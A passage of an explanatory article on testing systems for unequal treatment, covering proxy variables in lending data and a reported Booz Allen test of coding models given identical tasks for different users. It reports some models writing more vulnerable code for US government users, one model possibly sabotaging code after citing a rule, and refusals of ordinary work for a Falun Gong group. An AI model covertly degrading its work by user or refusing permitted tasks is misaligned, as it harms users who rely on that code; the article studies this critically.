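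Stand-ins can be less obvious than postcodes. One dataset that Huang and colleagues used for their prompts has a "relationship" field, with values that include husband and wife. A function that favoured husbands would favour men, but changing only the person's sex wouldn't reveal that bias. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such stand-ins and describe their bias rates as conservative for that reason.

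To find a stand-in, a tester needs data about real or realistic people, including the attribute that the function leaves out, to compare approval rates between groups. Deleting ethnicity from the data would make this check impossible, so it is better to keep ethnicity for testing and withhold it from the function. A difference in approval rates doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in ways that matter to the decision. But in the example above, the only difference is where people live, and the lender would have to justify treating the two areas differently.

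### Code that depends on who asks

Researchers can test for unequal treatment of users in a similar way, by keeping the request the same and changing the description of the user. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports such a test from 2026, covering four Chinese models (DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2.5) and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The models received eight programming tasks, such as building a login system or finding flaws in existing code. The system prompt had 27 variants that identified whom the code was for, such as a US federal agency, a Falun Gong organisation or a local football club. Other tests used longer descriptions of the user. Key tests ran up to 15 times because the same prompt can produce different outputs. Only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs received a vulnerability score, which Booz Allen attributes to refusals.

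According to Booz Allen, three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for a US government user than when the prompt named no user. The increases were 130%, 20% and 5%. Claude showed no such increase, and none of the models inserted a deliberate backdoor. The 5% increase could easily be chance, and the published results don't include margins of error. Also, if a model refuses different tasks for different users, the programs it does write aren't fully comparable.

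Some models also declined to help particular groups. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused to write an ordinary web application for a Falun Gong organisation, and China's ban on the group appeared in its written reasoning. In other tests, Booz Allen compared requests for US government tools directed at China with similar requests directed at Russia. Its chart shows refusal rates from 2% to 80% for the five models on the China-related tasks, which contradicts its statement that the Chinese models refused the China version in all cases. It also says that they complied with the Russia version.

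A user who gets an open refusal knows to look elsewhere, but worse code is harder to notice, and the user may rely on it. Booz Allen describes a case in which MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military work in its reasoning, then wrote the requested code anyway with an unusual number of flaws. A single case isn't enough to establish that the model sabotaged the code deliberately. It might instead write worse code when its instructions conflict.

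Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and works for US defence, civil and national security agencies, so it benefits if those agencies worry about Chinese models. That is a good reason to want confirmation from someone without the same interest, though it doesn't make the results wrong. The closest related work it cites, a late 2025 study by the security company CrowdStrike, also found that certain words in a prompt changed the average quality of code. That study lends some support, but it isn't an independent replication of these tests, because it came first and CrowdStrike sells security products too.

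Other researchers could repeat the code-quality tests fairly easily, because the task wording and most of the user descriptions are public. The China and Russia comparison would be harder to repeat exactly, because the published prompts leave out many names and details. A convincing replication would include more American models, since with only one, researchers can't tell whether the difference depends on the country or just the company. It would also report how much code each model wrote, since longer programs have more places for flaws.
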